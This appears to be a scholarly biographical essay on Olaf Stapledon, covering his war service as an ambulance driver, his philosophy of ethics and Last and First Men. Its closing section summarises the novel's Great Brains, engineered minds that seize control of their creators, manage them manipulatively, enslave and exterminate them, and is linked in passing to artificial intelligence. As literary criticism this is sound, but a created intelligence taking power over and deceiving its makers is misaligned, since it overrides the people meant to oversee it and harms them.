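# Olaf Stapledon (1886–1950): Liverpool philosopher and author of deep-future fiction

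## Childhood, Oxford and the ambulance convoy, 1886–1919

Olaf Stapledon (10 May 1886 – 6 September 1950) was an English philosopher, adult-education teacher and novelist. He lived for most of his life on the Wirral, the peninsula across the Mersey from Liverpool. He is known mainly for *Last and First Men* (1930), a fictional history of the next two billion years in which eighteen human species rise and fall. The narrator belongs to the last of these species and lives on Neptune. *Star Maker* (1937) covers the history of the whole cosmos in the same way. This kind of fiction, usually called future history, is written as a chronicle and follows species and civilisations rather than individual heroes.

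Arthur C. Clarke wrote that no other book had influenced his life more than *Last and First Men*, and the University of Liverpool's *Olaf Stapledon and the First World War* says the novel also influenced Doris Lessing and Brian Aldiss. Stapledon's one brief period of wider fame came in March 1949, when newspapers put him on their front pages as the only western European delegate the United States allowed to attend a peace conference in New York.

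### How the life is known

Most of what is known about Stapledon comes from the research of Robert Crossley, an American literary scholar. While corresponding with Stapledon's widow, Agnes, in 1981, Crossley asked whether anyone was writing a biography. Nobody was, and she offered him the job. *Memoirs and Confessions of a Publishing Scoundrel* (Crossley, 2026) describes his visit the next year to Stapledon's study, which Agnes had left almost untouched since 1950. It held drafts, correspondence, class outlines and a pocket diary for every year from 1900 to 1949. Agnes also had two suitcases under her bed, which Crossley did not know about on that visit. They held many hundreds of letters from the First World War, some with holes cut by the military censor. Crossley interviewed relatives and friends, and spent two years getting files from the FBI, the State Department and the immigration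 service. His biography, *Olaf Stapledon: Speaking for the Future*, appeared in 1994.

Leslie Fiedler, a much more famous critic, had already published *Olaf Stapledon: A Man Divided* (1983), which worked from the fiction to the life. Fiedler concluded that Stapledon was manic-depressive, that he hallucinated and that his private life had a streak of sadism and masochism. He asked why one of Stapledon's "most patently autobiographical characters" ends up in a madhouse, but by Crossley's account gave no grounds for thinking the character autobiographical. The book has no footnotes, and Fiedler interviewed none of the surviving family. Crossley was a rival with a grievance, since elderly friends of Stapledon were wary of him because of Fiedler, and this is a reason to discount his tone somewhat. His complaint about method still stands, because a story with a madman in it is very weak evidence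 that its author hallucinated.

Crossley's materials also have gaps. The early diaries are a real journal, but *Kindred Spirits*, Philmus's long review of the biography, points out that from about the outbreak of the war they are apparently little more than appointment books. That leaves the letters for 1914 to 1918. Stapledon knew a censor would read them, and he was writing to a young woman in Australia whom he hoped to marry and who thought that men who could fight should do so.

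### Family, school and Oxford

Stapledon's family made its money in shipping. His grandfather, a sea captain, set up a shipping agency after the Suez Canal opened in 1869 and represented the Blue Funnel Line. His father's work took the family to Port Said, at the canal's northern end. According to *Olaf Stapledon*, a short biography from Fantastic Writers and the Great War that draws on Crossley's work, he spent his first five years there, until his mother brought him back to England in 1891. Other summaries say six years. According to the same biography, the family business meant he never had to look for a job.

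Stapledon went to Abbotsholme, a progressive school in Derbyshire. According to Crossley, his diaries for 1901 to 1903 name books he was reading for pleasure, including *The Story of the Heavens*, *The Romance of Geology*, *Recent Advances in Astronomy* and *The Course of an Ice Age*. He also read Jules Verne. He told his father that science, and astronomy above all, would always be "a recreation subject" for him. Just before the Oxford entrance examinations, he noted that looking at the stars had kept him awake until midnight. He had therefore been thinking about the long timescales of his later books for almost thirty years before he wrote them, though nothing he wrote in between suggested them.

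Stapledon read history at Balliol College, Oxford, from 1905 and took his BA in 1909. As an undergraduate he volunteered at a boys' club in the Oxford slums, and Crossley dates the maturing of his social conscience from this work. He then taught for a year at Manchester Grammar School and spent two years in shipping offices in Liverpool and Port Said. He left shipping for social work and for his first classes with the Workers' Educational Association (WEA), which runs evening and part-time courses for working adults.

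Stapledon was also writing verse. *Latter-Day Psalms*, a volume of free verse full of what the University of Liverpool calls "spiritual ennui", missed the Christmas trade because late binding delayed its publication until three days before Christmas 1914. It sold very badly, and German bombs destroyed the remaining stock in the Second World War. Crossley's biography compares the verse form Stapledon had devised to a "ricketty wagon", and Philmus agrees.

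### Joining the ambulance unit

Stapledon was teaching in North Wales when the war began. Within days his students began leaving for the shipyards or emergency duties, and on 15 August 1914 he took a steamer home to Liverpool, which was already on a war footing. According to Fantastic Writers and the Great War's *Olaf Stapledon in the Great War*, which relies entirely on Crossley's biography, he nearly gave up his classes to enlist that November. At the start of 1915 he said he must enlist by spring at the latest.

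Stapledon's letters to Agnes show mixed feelings about fighting. A Chronicles review of *Talking Across the World*, Crossley's edition of the letters, quotes him as saying that he would not go "fighting abroad" if he could help it, because that was not our business, but also that he was "tired of letting other people fight while I dream". He had sent a copy of the *Psalms* to a Quaker woman known as "Auntie Nina". In January 1915 she replied, advising him to write to a man in Rouen who knew all about the Friends' Ambulance Unit (FAU), which Stapledon had never heard of.

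The FAU was a few months old. Quakers, or the Society of Friends, have a long tradition of refusing to bear arms, and in August 1914 some of the younger ones wanted something useful to do. Philip Baker appealed for volunteers in the Quaker weekly *The Friend* on 21 August, and the first training camp began in early September (Quakers in the World, *Friends Ambulance Unit (FAU) in WWI*). Scott (2014), in *From the archive*, reprints letters from those weeks and says the plan was contentious among Quakers at the time. A party of 43 reached France at the end of October.

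The arrangement let a man wear something close to a uniform without carrying a weapon, and work beside an army without coming under its orders. Stapledon's *Last Men in London* (1932), a sequel to *Last and First Men* that follows a young Englishman called Paul through the war, shows how this might work in practice. The ambulance men refuse to carry rifles and ammunition to the front in cars marked with a red cross. The French general threatens to get rid of them, but drops the matter because one of them is painting his portrait. When their own officers introduce rules the men dislike, the men cry "militarism" and the officers have to argue it out with them. The novel also raises the obvious objection that every volunteer who drives an ambulance releases somebody else to fight, so the volunteers were "helping to win the war" while claiming to stand apart from it. Paul ruefully admits that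 he wants to do both.

Stapledon told Agnes in January that he had applied. He said he would go only for an "essential, strenuous and if possible perilous job", because it would be terrible to feel he was shirking. He finished his term's teaching and signed on as a driver on 15 April 1915.

### With the convoy

Training, driving lessons and an appendix operation delayed Stapledon, and he took his ambulance, which his family had paid for, to France on 1 August, though some summaries date the start of his service to July. His convoy, Section Sanitaire Anglaise 13 (SSA 13), had about fifty drivers, mechanics and orderlies and was attached to a French infantry division. The convoy brought the wounded back from the front, sometimes under shellfire, and he soon learned the detachment he needed to drive fast while men screamed behind him.

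Much of the time there was little to do. The letters are full of meals, walks, borrowed books, petty feuds, souvenir hunting in ruined towns and talk about girlfriends, pacifism and psychology. The convoy played rugby against the French soldiers, and in the winter of 1917–18 a kick to the head during a match put Stapledon in hospital for five days. It was his only injury, apart from a dose of gas towards the end. He missed the full force of the German offensive of 1918, and in the last weeks he followed the French infantry into territory the Germans had held. Some of his colleagues fared worse. He remained with the Unit until January 1919.

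Stapledon kept most of the bloodshed out of his letters because of the censor, and his fullest account of it is in the novel. A score of French soldiers march past a gateway, singing and joking with the English, and a shell bursts out of sight. Paul runs into the road and finds all of them down, one slowly moving the stump of an arm. As he lifts the living onto stretchers, he notices a bloodstained letter sticking out of a torn pocket. Earlier, in a quieter stretch of the war, Paul takes a man with a smashed head for dead and drives on along a shelled road. The next car stops, and the man turns out to be alive. Stapledon wrote in the preface that the section draws "to some extent" on personal experience but "is none the less fiction". Although it is good evidence for the sort of thing SSA 13 met with, it is poor evidence that any particular scene happened to him.

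He wrote poems, fiction and a philosophical book called "In a Glass Darkly" whenever he could. One early fragment of the book survives. Philmus infers from Crossley's notes that Stapledon kept at this project for about a decade under changing titles, and considers it a distant prototype of *Last and First Men*. Stapledon published only three pieces during the war, all in 1916. One was an unsigned essay in the *Friends Ambulance Unit Monthly Magazine*, identified as his by the pencilled initials "W.O.S." at the end. Another, "The Reflections of an Ambulance Orderly", appeared anonymously in *The Friend* and argued for keeping the FAU going. García Landa's *A Bibliography of Literary Theory, Criticism and Philology* dates it to 14 April 1916.

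The French gave him the Croix de Guerre, a medal for bravery, but accounts of the award differ slightly. According to the chronology taken from Crossley, he heard on 8 November 1918, three days before the Armistice, that he was one of four Englishmen whom the French had cited for heroism, with the phrase "careless of danger". The University of Liverpool puts the award after the Armistice. Both are probably right, since news of a citation can arrive before the medal. According to Chronicles, the whole unit was decorated along with him. That agrees with the novel, where the convoy wins the right to paint the cross on its cars and some members earn it individually. But the novel sets this after an earlier offensive, well before the end of the war, so either SSA 13 had a previous citation or Stapledon moved the episode.

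At home he threw the medal into a drawer. The University of Liverpool, following Crossley, says he never referred to it in his writings about the war. That can only mean his own medal, because the men in the novel debate whether pacifists can decently wear the ribbon. They feel that refusing would insult the French army and that accepting is "too ridiculous", but they accept.

### Was he a conscientious objector?

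Short accounts of Stapledon often call him one. Ewing (2026), in *Last Men in London by Olaf Stapledon*, goes further and writes that he "refused the call-up into the army". But Stapledon joined the FAU in April 1915, and Britain had no conscription until early 1916, so he had no call-up to refuse and could have gone on teaching.

Stapledon was not a Quaker, and in 1935 he wrote that he had never thought killing wrong in all circumstances. "It was war, modern war, that was wrong", he explained. He also objected to nationalism, militarism and the habit of handing one's responsibility to an authority unfit to hold it. His conscientious objection left room for other kinds of fighting. In the novel, Paul likewise concludes that a war between nations is always wrong, but that fighting "for revolution and a new world-order might become necessary".

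The term "conscientious objector" suits Stapledon better from 1916 on. Once the state could compel men to serve, staying with the ambulances became a decision not to fight. In the novel, some people leave the convoy to enlist and others go to prison for their pacifism, but Stapledon did neither. He was a conscientious objector in the sense that he refused, for reasons of conscience, to carry a rifle in that war, but in these years he was not a pacifist and did not defy the authorities. He did not campaign for pacifism until the 1930s.

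### The essay and the novel

The 1935 statement comes from "Experiences in the Friends' Ambulance Unit", Stapledon's chapter in Julian Bell's *We did not fight*, a collection of memoirs by "war resisters". Other contributors included the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the Communist leader Harry Pollitt. Stapledon warned that his story was one of "long and inconclusive heart-searching" and ended in a "perhaps inglorious" compromise by a "thoroughly bewildered young man".

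Three years earlier, in the novel, he had given Paul a much firmer statement of pacifism. Dining with an army chaplain in a railway restaurant while on leave, Paul suddenly finds words for his beliefs. To fight for one's nation "in a world insane with nationalism", he says, is "an offence against the spirit". Readers tend to take Paul for Stapledon, and Ewing even gives Paul the Croix de Guerre, although the war chapter never names him among the men who earned it. A better reason to distinguish the two is that Stapledon surely put himself in the convoy as well as Paul. The book's Neptunian narrator is supposed to be speaking through the brain of a living Englishman, and he lists this "colourless but useful creature", who keeps dwelling on his own small hardships, among the convoy's members.

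Crossley quotes the restaurant speech when he discusses Stapledon's conflict over the war, and comments that refusing to fight was the honourable course. Philmus objects that Crossley seems to credit the young Stapledon of 1915 with a conclusion he reached almost twenty years later, and that this conclusion "rationalizes away" a division which never healed. Philmus sees the novel as a sign that Stapledon was still struggling with the question in 1932.

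Philmus has the better case on the dates. If Stapledon had already decided that national war was an offence against the spirit, he would not have told people in January that he must enlist by the spring. His letters to Agnes that winter were mostly about danger, and about not wanting other men to face it for him. His 1916 article in the *Friend* defends the ambulance compromise, but this is still some way short of Paul's verdict. It is harder to argue that the novel as a whole hides his ambivalence. Paul thinks of joining the army every time he goes home on leave and is ashamed when he compares his life with the trenches, and the convoy faithfully admires the British Army while disapproving of it. Only the speech in the restaurant leaves the ambivalence out, and the "thoroughly bewildered young man" of the 1935 essay sounds much more like the writer of the letters than like the man giving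 that speech.

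## The philosopher and adult-education teacher, 1912–1939

Stapledon returned to teaching adults after the war and continued for decades. He taught on Merseyside for the Workers' Educational Association and for the University of Liverpool's extramural department, which ran non-degree courses for the public.

According to Archives Hub's *The Manuscripts, Correspondence and Books of Olaf Stapledon*, his lecture notes run from the early 1920s to 1950 and cover political, literary and educational topics as well as philosophy. The catalogue suggests that explaining history, literature and philosophy to a class clarified his own ideas. Some of the lectures were close to his later fiction. *What I learned on my research trip (part 2)* (2013) mentions notes for "Interplanetary Man", "Ourselves and the Future" and "Humanism and Superhumanism".

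### A lecture on the future

Stapledon gave a lecture called "Possible Futures" several times between the wars. Andy Sawyer, then science fiction librarian at the University of Liverpool, summarises its three "degrees of futurity": our personal futures, the next century, and the far future of millions of years. This order suits an evening class, since everybody has already thought about their own future. The 2013 account lists slightly different ranges: the next century, "1-10,000 years", and millions of years. Either the notes contain four ranges and each reader picked out three, or Stapledon changed the scheme between lectures.

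For the next century he offered political scenarios, including a dominant United States, a "modified capitalism" in Russia and a China of vast potential. Sawyer finds these prescient. They were good guesses, but a lecturer who sketches several scenarios will usually get some right. For the far future he asked whether there would be men at all, and answered "certainly not like us". He left the class to consider whether change would go on getting faster or everything would stagnate, and whether a new intelligent species or an improved humanity would appear. In his lecture notes, quoted on the University of Liverpool's *Olaf Stapledon Timeline for Last and First Men*, he wrote that nobody can tell what will happen except that it will be "utterly different".

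The notes for "Possible Futures" are undated, so the lecture could have tried out ideas for *Last and First Men* or summarized the book for people who had not read it.

### The doctorate and his academic standing

The University of Liverpool gave Stapledon a PhD in 1925 for a thesis on "Meaning". The final version survives in his papers as the University of Liverpool's *Corrected Typescript of Meaning*. Most sources say the degree was in philosophy, but the university's *Brief History of the Department of Philosophy* gives the subject as "Philosophical Psychology". The two subjects were hardly separate at Liverpool, because Alexander Mair, the professor of philosophy who guided Stapledon's early studies, was in effect the professor of psychology too. In the three years after his doctorate, Stapledon published two articles in the *International Journal of Ethics* and one in *The Open Court*,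 an American magazine.

Stapledon was not a university lecturer in the usual sense and never held a full-time academic post. The University of Liverpool's *Olaf Stapledon Collection* and the Digital Heritage Lab's *Olaf Stapledon Archive* both call him a lecturer for the WEA and the University, but this is true only of the extramural classes. The *Collection* also says he published academic essays "as a lecturer" from 1908, when he was still an undergraduate at Oxford. According to the Liverpool department's history, he "was never a member of the Philosophy Department", though his portrait hangs in its building.

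Liverpool had very few philosophy posts. For much of the 1930s the department had two permanent philosophers, Alan Dorward and J. E. Turner, and when Mair died in 1927 the University filled his chair by private enquiry and invitation. Stapledon could also manage without a salary. SF Encyclopedia's *Stapledon, Olaf* records his admission in *Waking World* (1934) that he lived "chiefly on dividends and other ill-gotten gains". He was a socialist who taught working people in the evenings, and he sounds a little uncomfortable joking about his income.

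Stapledon nonetheless had contact with other philosophers. Dorward, a friend, held weekly meetings at his own house for staff and interested members of the public. Turner and another Liverpool philosopher, L. A. Reid, read the whole manuscript of Stapledon's first philosophical book, as did the Master of Balliol.

### *A Modern Theory of Ethics*

That book appeared in 1929. Biographical notes commonly say that it grew out of the doctorate, but this is only a reasonable guess. Stapledon's preface thanks Mair for criticising "the first experiments which led up to the writing of this book". The thesis may well have been one of these experiments, but he never mentions it. He does credit the three articles, which supplied the introduction and most of two chapters.

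The introduction explains why the subject matters, and Stapledon based it on *The Need for Ethics*, his article in the *Open Court* of April 1927. In the article he argued that three doubts had been spreading since before the war: that the universe might be indifferent to human wishes, that people might care at heart only for their animal instincts, and that the word "good" might mean nothing. He set aside the first doubt because only a mind that knew the whole universe could judge it. He thought the other two were urgent because people had begun to act on them.

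His evidence against the cynics came from the war. He granted that men had enlisted out of boredom, to get away from their families, or because a woman had handed them a white feather, the token of cowardice. But even a man who joined up only to save face, he argued, had to believe that shirking really was shameful. Stapledon concluded that people can be loyal to something other than themselves, even if they choose a poor object for that loyalty, such as the nation. When he revised the article for the book, he added that Fascism might be nationalism's "final, though long-drawn-out paroxysm". This was too optimistic, as he admitted it might be.

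In *A Modern Theory of Ethics*, Stapledon (1929) asked what a loyal person owes and why, and worked towards his answer by rejecting two others. The Oxford philosopher F. H. Bradley had held that a person must be moral because that is the only way to become his true self, which is a social self. Stapledon admired much of this but thought it egoistic underneath. He argued that if a man ought to give his life for a cause, the reason cannot be that dying will complete him. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore had held that good is a simple quality that nobody can define. Stapledon objected that such a quality would just be present or absent, as a colour is, and that its absence could not oblige anyone to do anything.

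Stapledon's own theory of ethics starts from needs. A plant needs light whether or not it is conscious, so living things have tendencies before they have desires. He took this idea further with help from the "hormic" school of psychology, which explained behaviour by purposive drives and held that conscious striving always takes up an existing tendency. "Good" then means the fulfilment of a tendency or capacity, or whatever helps to fulfil it. Good food nourishes, for example, and a good knife suits somebody who needs to cut. "Better" means more fulfilling. When parts combine into a whole with new powers, as cells do in an animal, the fulfilment of the whole normally counts for more than that of the parts.

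He drew some odd conclusions from this. He wrote that if atoms turned out to have purposes, some good would occur even when a man fell off a cliff and died, because his atoms would be freely doing what atoms do. The loss of the man would far outweigh this good.

Stapledon then turns to "ought". If a man wanted to reach Paris tonight, he ought to have gone by air, and this "ought" depends entirely on his purpose. Moral obligation also depends on a need, but the need can be anyone's. Stapledon argues that whenever we want something, we already treat some need as having a claim on whoever can serve it. Once we admit one such claim, we cannot consistently refuse the rest, including those of creatures we have never heard of. We have to weigh them all, and the ideal is the greatest possible fulfilment of the capacities of the universe.

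The weakest part of Stapledon's argument is the move from one claim to all of them. I can want my dinner without supposing that my hunger obliges everyone else. Stapledon answered that the sense of a claim is "a brute fact of experience", which he could not explain further, and he asked readers to look into their own experience. This is honest, but it leaves him with little to say to a reader who finds no such sense there.

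### Why fulfilment needs other people

Stapledon argued for community by asking why, if the ideal is a mind that knows everything and wills the good, there should be more than one such mind. He answered partly that the work needs many hands and "many exploring brains", but his more important reason was that some capacities arise only between people. The man in the moon, for example, has no chance of companionship, loyalty or love. Yet Stapledon did not want individuals to exist for the sake of society. He rejected the picture of society as a piece of music in which the players matter only for the sound, because whatever is good about a social order comes from the needs and capacities of the people in it.

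The politics he drew from this was a "personalistic socialism" which would level people up "but not down" and free them from lives of drudgery. He also thought some fulfilments were worth more than others, so in a shipwreck it might be right to save one uniquely valuable person rather than many others, and that person ought to sacrifice the others. He immediately doubted whether anyone could be justified in acting on this, because people are worst at judging their own importance. He was less cautious about eugenics, and called for an end to "the production of individuals who are defective physically or mentally", though he insisted that people already alive have rights, whatever their abilities.

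### Ecstasy, and the trouble it makes

The last chapters describe three moods. In moral zeal, nothing seems to matter except the fight against evil. In disillusion, nothing seems worth much except avoiding pain. In the third mood, which Stapledon called ecstasy, a person admires the universe as a whole, including its defeats. A smell, the curve of a limb or a tragic play can bring it on, but he thought it was clearest in grave danger or final defeat, when a person close to panic may also be "an exultant onlooker". He suspected that a form of ecstasy had at times led "us" to admire even the horrors of war, presumably drawing on his own experience as an ambulance driver.

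Stapledon distinguished ecstasy from what the great mystics report. He thought that a person in ecstasy sees the familiar world, not a hidden reality, and finds an excellence in it that he had missed. The person still cares about ordinary things, and may defend them more actively than before.

Stapledon saw that this was a serious objection to his own theory that good simply is fulfilment. In ecstasy a person finds the universe good even while supposing that every enterprise of every mind in it will fail, so it is unclear what is being fulfilled. Either the theory is false, or ecstasy is an illusion, or there is some fulfilment that nobody has noticed.

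Stapledon first considered whether ecstasy is an illusion. Perhaps the body, roused by an emergency, produces a burst of cheerfulness that the mind then attributes to the universe. He thought this unlikely in someone too crushed to perform the simplest action. Or perhaps, as a psychoanalyst might say, ecstasy satisfies a buried childhood craving. Stapledon replied that one could just as well call the craving an early attempt at ecstasy. His replies are fair, and he admitted that they did not prove the experience genuine.

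Stapledon suggested that the cosmos might have the unity of a work of art. The hero's defeat in a tragedy contributes to the excellence of the play, and everything thwarted in the world might likewise find fulfilment through its place in the whole. He conceded that the only evidence for this was ecstasy, and that the kind of fulfilment involved was "altogether obscure".

I do not think this rescues the definition. Stapledon himself had objected to Moore that goodness makes no sense apart from some need or lack, and a cosmos that is perfect whatever happens lacks nothing. Also, unlike a tragic hero in a play, the people whose defeats make up the cosmic pattern really suffer them, and most will never see the pattern.

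A more modest reply can be drawn from an earlier part of the book. There Stapledon says that if the universe is a timeless and perfect whole, moral obligation does not apply to it, though we may still admire it. Our duties are to the creatures within it that have unmet needs. On this view, nobody can use ecstasy as an excuse for leaving others in misery. But this gives "good" two meanings, what we should serve and what we can only admire, and Stapledon began with only one.

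### How much can human minds know?

The SF Encyclopedia overstates Stapledon's doubts when it lists "the hopeless inadequacy of human faculties for the discovery of truth" among the book's main ideas. He thought that human beings understand only a little, and badly, but might come to understand more. He accepted that minds in other stellar systems might be condemning our best ideals, and be right to, and that the lights we steer by might be "Jack-o'-lanterns leading us utterly astray". But he had no doubt that an objective ideal exists, and he thought that developing our minds was the way to discover anything better than we can now conceive.

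### Personality-in-community and spirit

In the 1930s Stapledon restated these ideas for a larger audience in *Waking World* and then in *Philosophy and Living* (1939), a two-volume Pelican paperback. Philmus considers *Philosophy and Living* his fullest exposition of "personality-in-community", his ideal that distinct individuals become fully themselves only through mutual insight and a shared life. In a journal article of July 1942, quoted in the 2013 archive account, he explained community as "mutual mental achievement, mutual valuing, and mutual responsibility", and compared a person without it to a "frost bitten seedling". This ideal excludes both a community that absorbs its members and private self-improvement that ignores other people, as Stapledon's thinking already did in 1929.

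"Spirit" is harder to define. Smith, in *Voices to the Future*, draws on Stapledon's notes for a student debate in Manchester in 1947, and takes loyalty to the spirit to mean living with increased sensitivity and love, together with greater awareness of the world and creative action. Stapledon could use the word in this sense without committing himself to a god or an afterlife. Smith's reading is safer than the Archives Hub's grander definition, "the creative life-force of the universe", which fits badly with Stapledon's 1929 book. There he rejected deriving good from a life force and remarked that nobody in a decaying civilisation would find the argument persuasive.

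Smith also finds a second kind of religious experience in the 1947 notes, a silent worship of a reality beyond description. Serving the spirit and worshipping the universe are recognisably the obligation and the ecstasy of 1929, and Stapledon still held to both.

### Towards fiction

Stapledon dated the preface of his *Ethics* January 1929 and published *Last and First Men* the following year. Fantastic Writers and the Great War attributes his turn to fiction to anxiety about where humanity was going and whether it could stay human on the way. The SF Encyclopedia attributes it to his low opinion of human faculties, since all his stories use some device to get beyond them. Both explanations are inferences from the books, but the second has good support in the *Ethics*, where Stapledon argued that better minds than ours might recognise a better ideal. He could not argue for what they would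 see, because he had only a human mind, but in a novel he could invent such a mind and have it speak.

Stapledon wrote that most people consider ethical inquiry "a priggish and futile occupation", and he himself called the subject hackneyed and tedious. Later critics have tended to agree that stating his philosophy directly did not suit him. Smith reports that John Huntington reviewed two letters Stapledon wrote to an imaginary great-grandson and saw in them Stapledon's "failure" to convey his philosophy.

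The *Ethics* offers one more reason in its account of how people reach ecstasy. Stapledon admitted that he had no proof that the universe deserves admiration. But he believed that people reach ecstasy most richly through works of art that combine human strivings into a tragic whole. A history of mankind up to its extinction could be such a work.

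## The fiction, 1930–1950

Stapledon always said that *Last and First Men* began with a vision of the future that came to him on the sea cliffs of North Wales. According to Crossley, he was watching seals in the water below. The seals probably inspired the book's Seal Men, who are among humanity's descendants on Venus. Philmus takes this connection from Crossley's biography.

The vision can only have been a start. Stapledon had already spent years on the philosophical manuscript he began in the ambulance convoy, by then called "The Sleeping Beauty". In 1926 he put a skylight in his attic for his telescope. An essay from that year by the astronomer James Jeans prompted a sequence of poems called "Metaphysical Posters", which he abandoned. In the Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Robert Crossley* (2021), Crossley also names "The Last Judgment", by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, as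 a rich source of ideas, but early in 1931 Stapledon told Haldane's sister, the novelist Naomi Mitchison, that many of her brother's projections were "unjustified". In *Last and First Men*, Stapledon (1930) thanked three Liverpool professors, whom he had been "pestering", for help with the science, and excused them from blame for his extravagances.

He planned the book on huge colour-coded charts. This was an old habit. *A Dread Mystery, Compelling Adoration* (Canavan, 2016) describes a chart from Stapledon's boyhood that covers English history from before AD 500 to about 1900 in fifty-year steps. The charts for the novels, some the size of posters, use a scale of 400 years to the inch, then 4,000, and eventually 400 billion. At ten trillion years, Stapledon noted in the margin that the Earth "would still be habitable (apart from accidents)".

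The printed book has five time scales. Arthur C. Clarke copied them out as a boy, and he gives some of the figures in *Last and first man of vision* (Times Higher Education, 1995), his review of Crossley's biography. The first scale runs from 2000 BC to AD 4000. The fourth runs from the formation of the planets, two billion years ago, to the end of man, two billion years from now. The fifth runs from ten trillion years ago to five trillion years from now, and it places those same two events an eighth of an inch apart. Even that exaggerates the gap, which on a true scale would be less than a three-thousandth of the chart. Clarke points out that astronomers in 1930 thought the universe was about a thousand times older than they did when he wrote the review.

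### Myth and prophecy

*Last and First Men* came out in October 1930. In the preface Stapledon called it "an essay in myth creation", not a prophecy. He defined a true myth as one that expresses, often tragically, the highest admirations possible within a culture. A false myth either goes beyond what the culture can believe or admires something less than the best the culture knows. He did not claim to have written a true myth, but his definition explains why he took such trouble over the science and why the story had to be sad. He wrote that he had made the human race destroy itself "for aesthetic purposes", and that he hoped the League of Nations would succeed where it fails in the book.

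A second introduction follows, in which the Neptunian narrator insists that everything is true and that Stapledon only thinks he is writing fiction. Canavan argues that this reintroduces prophecy and, with it, fatalism. This seems to read too much into a device that Stapledon had just explained to his readers, and the narrator himself only asks them to "pretend" to believe him. Stapledon's later remarks, in which he reproached himself for failing to foresee the rise of fascism, are better evidence for Canavan's view, since he need not have minded if he had written only myth. Penguin reprinted the novel among the first ten Pelicans, a non-fiction series, and Fantastic Writers and the Great War attributes this to the book's standing as "scientific" prophecy.

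### Eighteen species in two billion years

The First Men are our own species, and they take up most of the first six of the sixteen chapters. They ruin Europe in a series of wars and unite under a crude Americanised world state, which eventually collapses. Much later, a new civilisation in Patagonia accidentally starts an atomic chain reaction that kills everyone except a few dozen people in the Arctic. The Second Men appear about ten million years later. They are large, long-lived and almost free of egotism, but a long struggle with invaders from Mars ends their civilisation. The small, six-fingered Third Men make the Fourth, who make the Fifth. When the Earth becomes uninhabitable, the Fifth Men move to Venus and exterminate its natives. Three more human species live there, one of them winged, before a solar disaster forces the Eighth Men to design a ninth species for life on Neptune.

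The designers of the Ninth Men get it wrong, making them delicate miniatures on a planet of earthquakes and violent winds. Their descendants decline into hoofed grazers, carnivores, seals and tiny flying mammals. After three hundred million years, a rabbit-like creature, hunted almost to extinction, takes refuge in the scrub, starts using its forepaws to dig and climb, and evolves into the Tenth Men. In about a paragraph, Stapledon later covers another three hundred million years in which the Fourteenth Men rise to world civilisation and fall back into savagery.

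Philmus compares this pattern with Oswald Spengler's theory that civilisations grow and decay like organisms. The comparison suits the Fourteenth Men very well but later species less well. The Fifteenth Men set out to abolish disease, suffocating toil, senility, misunderstanding and ill-will, and they succeed. Progress is fairly steady from then on, and each of the last three species is deliberately created by the one before. The Sixteenth Men can steer their planet, but they cannot reconcile their loyalty to life with their growing impulse to stand back and admire the whole struggle. Stapledon had left the same conflict, between duty and ecstasy, unresolved in his *Ethics*. The Sixteenth Men conclude that a single brain can go no further, and work towards a species whose minds can join.

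The second attempt produces the Eighteenth and Last Men, who have many sub-sexes and an astronomical eye on top of the head. The narrator says that a visitor from our time would no more notice their spiritual culture than a cat in London notices finance. But Parrinder (2012), in *The Earth is My Footstool*, argues that Stapledon's superhuman beings are not beyond human comprehension after all. He is right about what Stapledon describes, which is mostly bodies, families and philosophical worries that we can recognise.

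The dying solar system kills the Last Men too. They try to scatter the seeds of life among the stars, and the youngest of them tells the others that "it is very good to have been man". Canavan finds this closer to denial than to acceptance, because by then the Last Men can hardly remember why the scattering mattered. But the speaker also asks whether the universe is really beautiful and whether human agony adds anything to it, and admits that nobody can be sure. Someone in denial would probably not have raised those questions.

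### The Great Brains

The Fourth Men are the book's best-known invention. Their makers, the Third Men, regard the reshaping of living things as a sacred art. When they turn to their own species, one party argues that brain and hand distinguish man. Machines have already outclassed the hand, but "brain will never be outclassed", so they should breed for brain alone and let machinery do the work of the other organs. They could then ask the new being whether souls are immortal, and safely give it control of all human affairs. The governing caste objects that developing one faculty at the expense of the rest will produce a very inharmonious creature. The narrator suspects the governors of fearing for their jobs but finds their arguments cogent, and most people agree with them. A few of the governors go ahead with the plan in secret.

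The experimenters fertilise a human ovum in a laboratory, stunt the body's growth and stimulate the cerebral hemispheres. Their first success is a brain twelve feet across, which goes mad and dies after four years. Four centuries later they grow another in a concrete turret forty feet wide, whose walls are full of pigeon-holes for the brain cells to spread into. The brain has a pump for a heart, a chemical factory for a stomach and enormous human hands. It takes eight years to reach the mental level of a newborn baby and nearly fifty to reach that of a bright adolescent.

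Crossley told the Science Fiction Book Club that the Great Brains episode seems to anticipate artificial intelligence. It does in one respect, since the Third Men come to depend on a cleverer mind that does not share their feelings. But the Great Brains are living human tissue, not computing machines. The machinery only keeps them alive, and those who argued for breeding them assumed that no machine would ever match a brain.

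The first Brain has almost no instincts except curiosity, and it solves the Third Men's social problems for amusement. They ask its advice more and more, until it rules the state as an autocrat. It has no sympathy for its subjects, but it has worked out their psychology accurately and manages them as a skilled trainer manages animals. After three thousand years it grows about ten thousand more Brains from cells of its own body, because it needs colleagues for its research. The Third Men gradually become the Brains' servants.

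Three thousand years later the research stalls. The Brains feel that they know almost everything and yet "really knew nothing", and they cannot turn to friends, exercise or art for relief. They decide to multiply themselves a thousandfold and to slaughter every useless animal to save on upkeep. The Third Men rebel in response. The farmers withhold food from the turrets, and some of the Brains starve.

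The remaining Brains survive because of an old rival experiment. While one party of Third Men was breeding the first Brain, another was trying to breed mediums who could talk to the dead, but produced only abnormally suggestible people. The Brains turn this breed into an army of telepathically controlled slaves, which kills all the other Third Men except a few laboratory specimens.

Winning brings the Brains no nearer the truth. They torture the captives for thousands of years, looking for a better kind of brain tissue, and slowly notice that the captives value love, art, one another and the activity of their bodies as clear-sightedly as the Brains value knowledge. The Brains conclude that their own most serious defect is "the limitation of their insight into values", and that it comes from having too little body and too little of the lower brain. Since they cannot mend this in themselves,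 they design the Fifth Men, who are complete human beings.

The Brains design the Fifth Men with great care, limiting their lives to about three thousand years so that they will not mistake themselves for life's final form. Stapledon compares the achievement to a blind race studying physics and inventing eyes. But the Brains never learn to love anything. They want the Fifth Men to reach perfect knowledge on their behalf, but fail to understand them and try to tyrannise over them. In the war that follows, the last Brains are "starved or blown to pieces".

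Stapledon evidently did not think that the better minds he had imagined in the *Ethics* would simply be more intelligent ones.

### *Odd John*, *Star Maker* and *Sirius*

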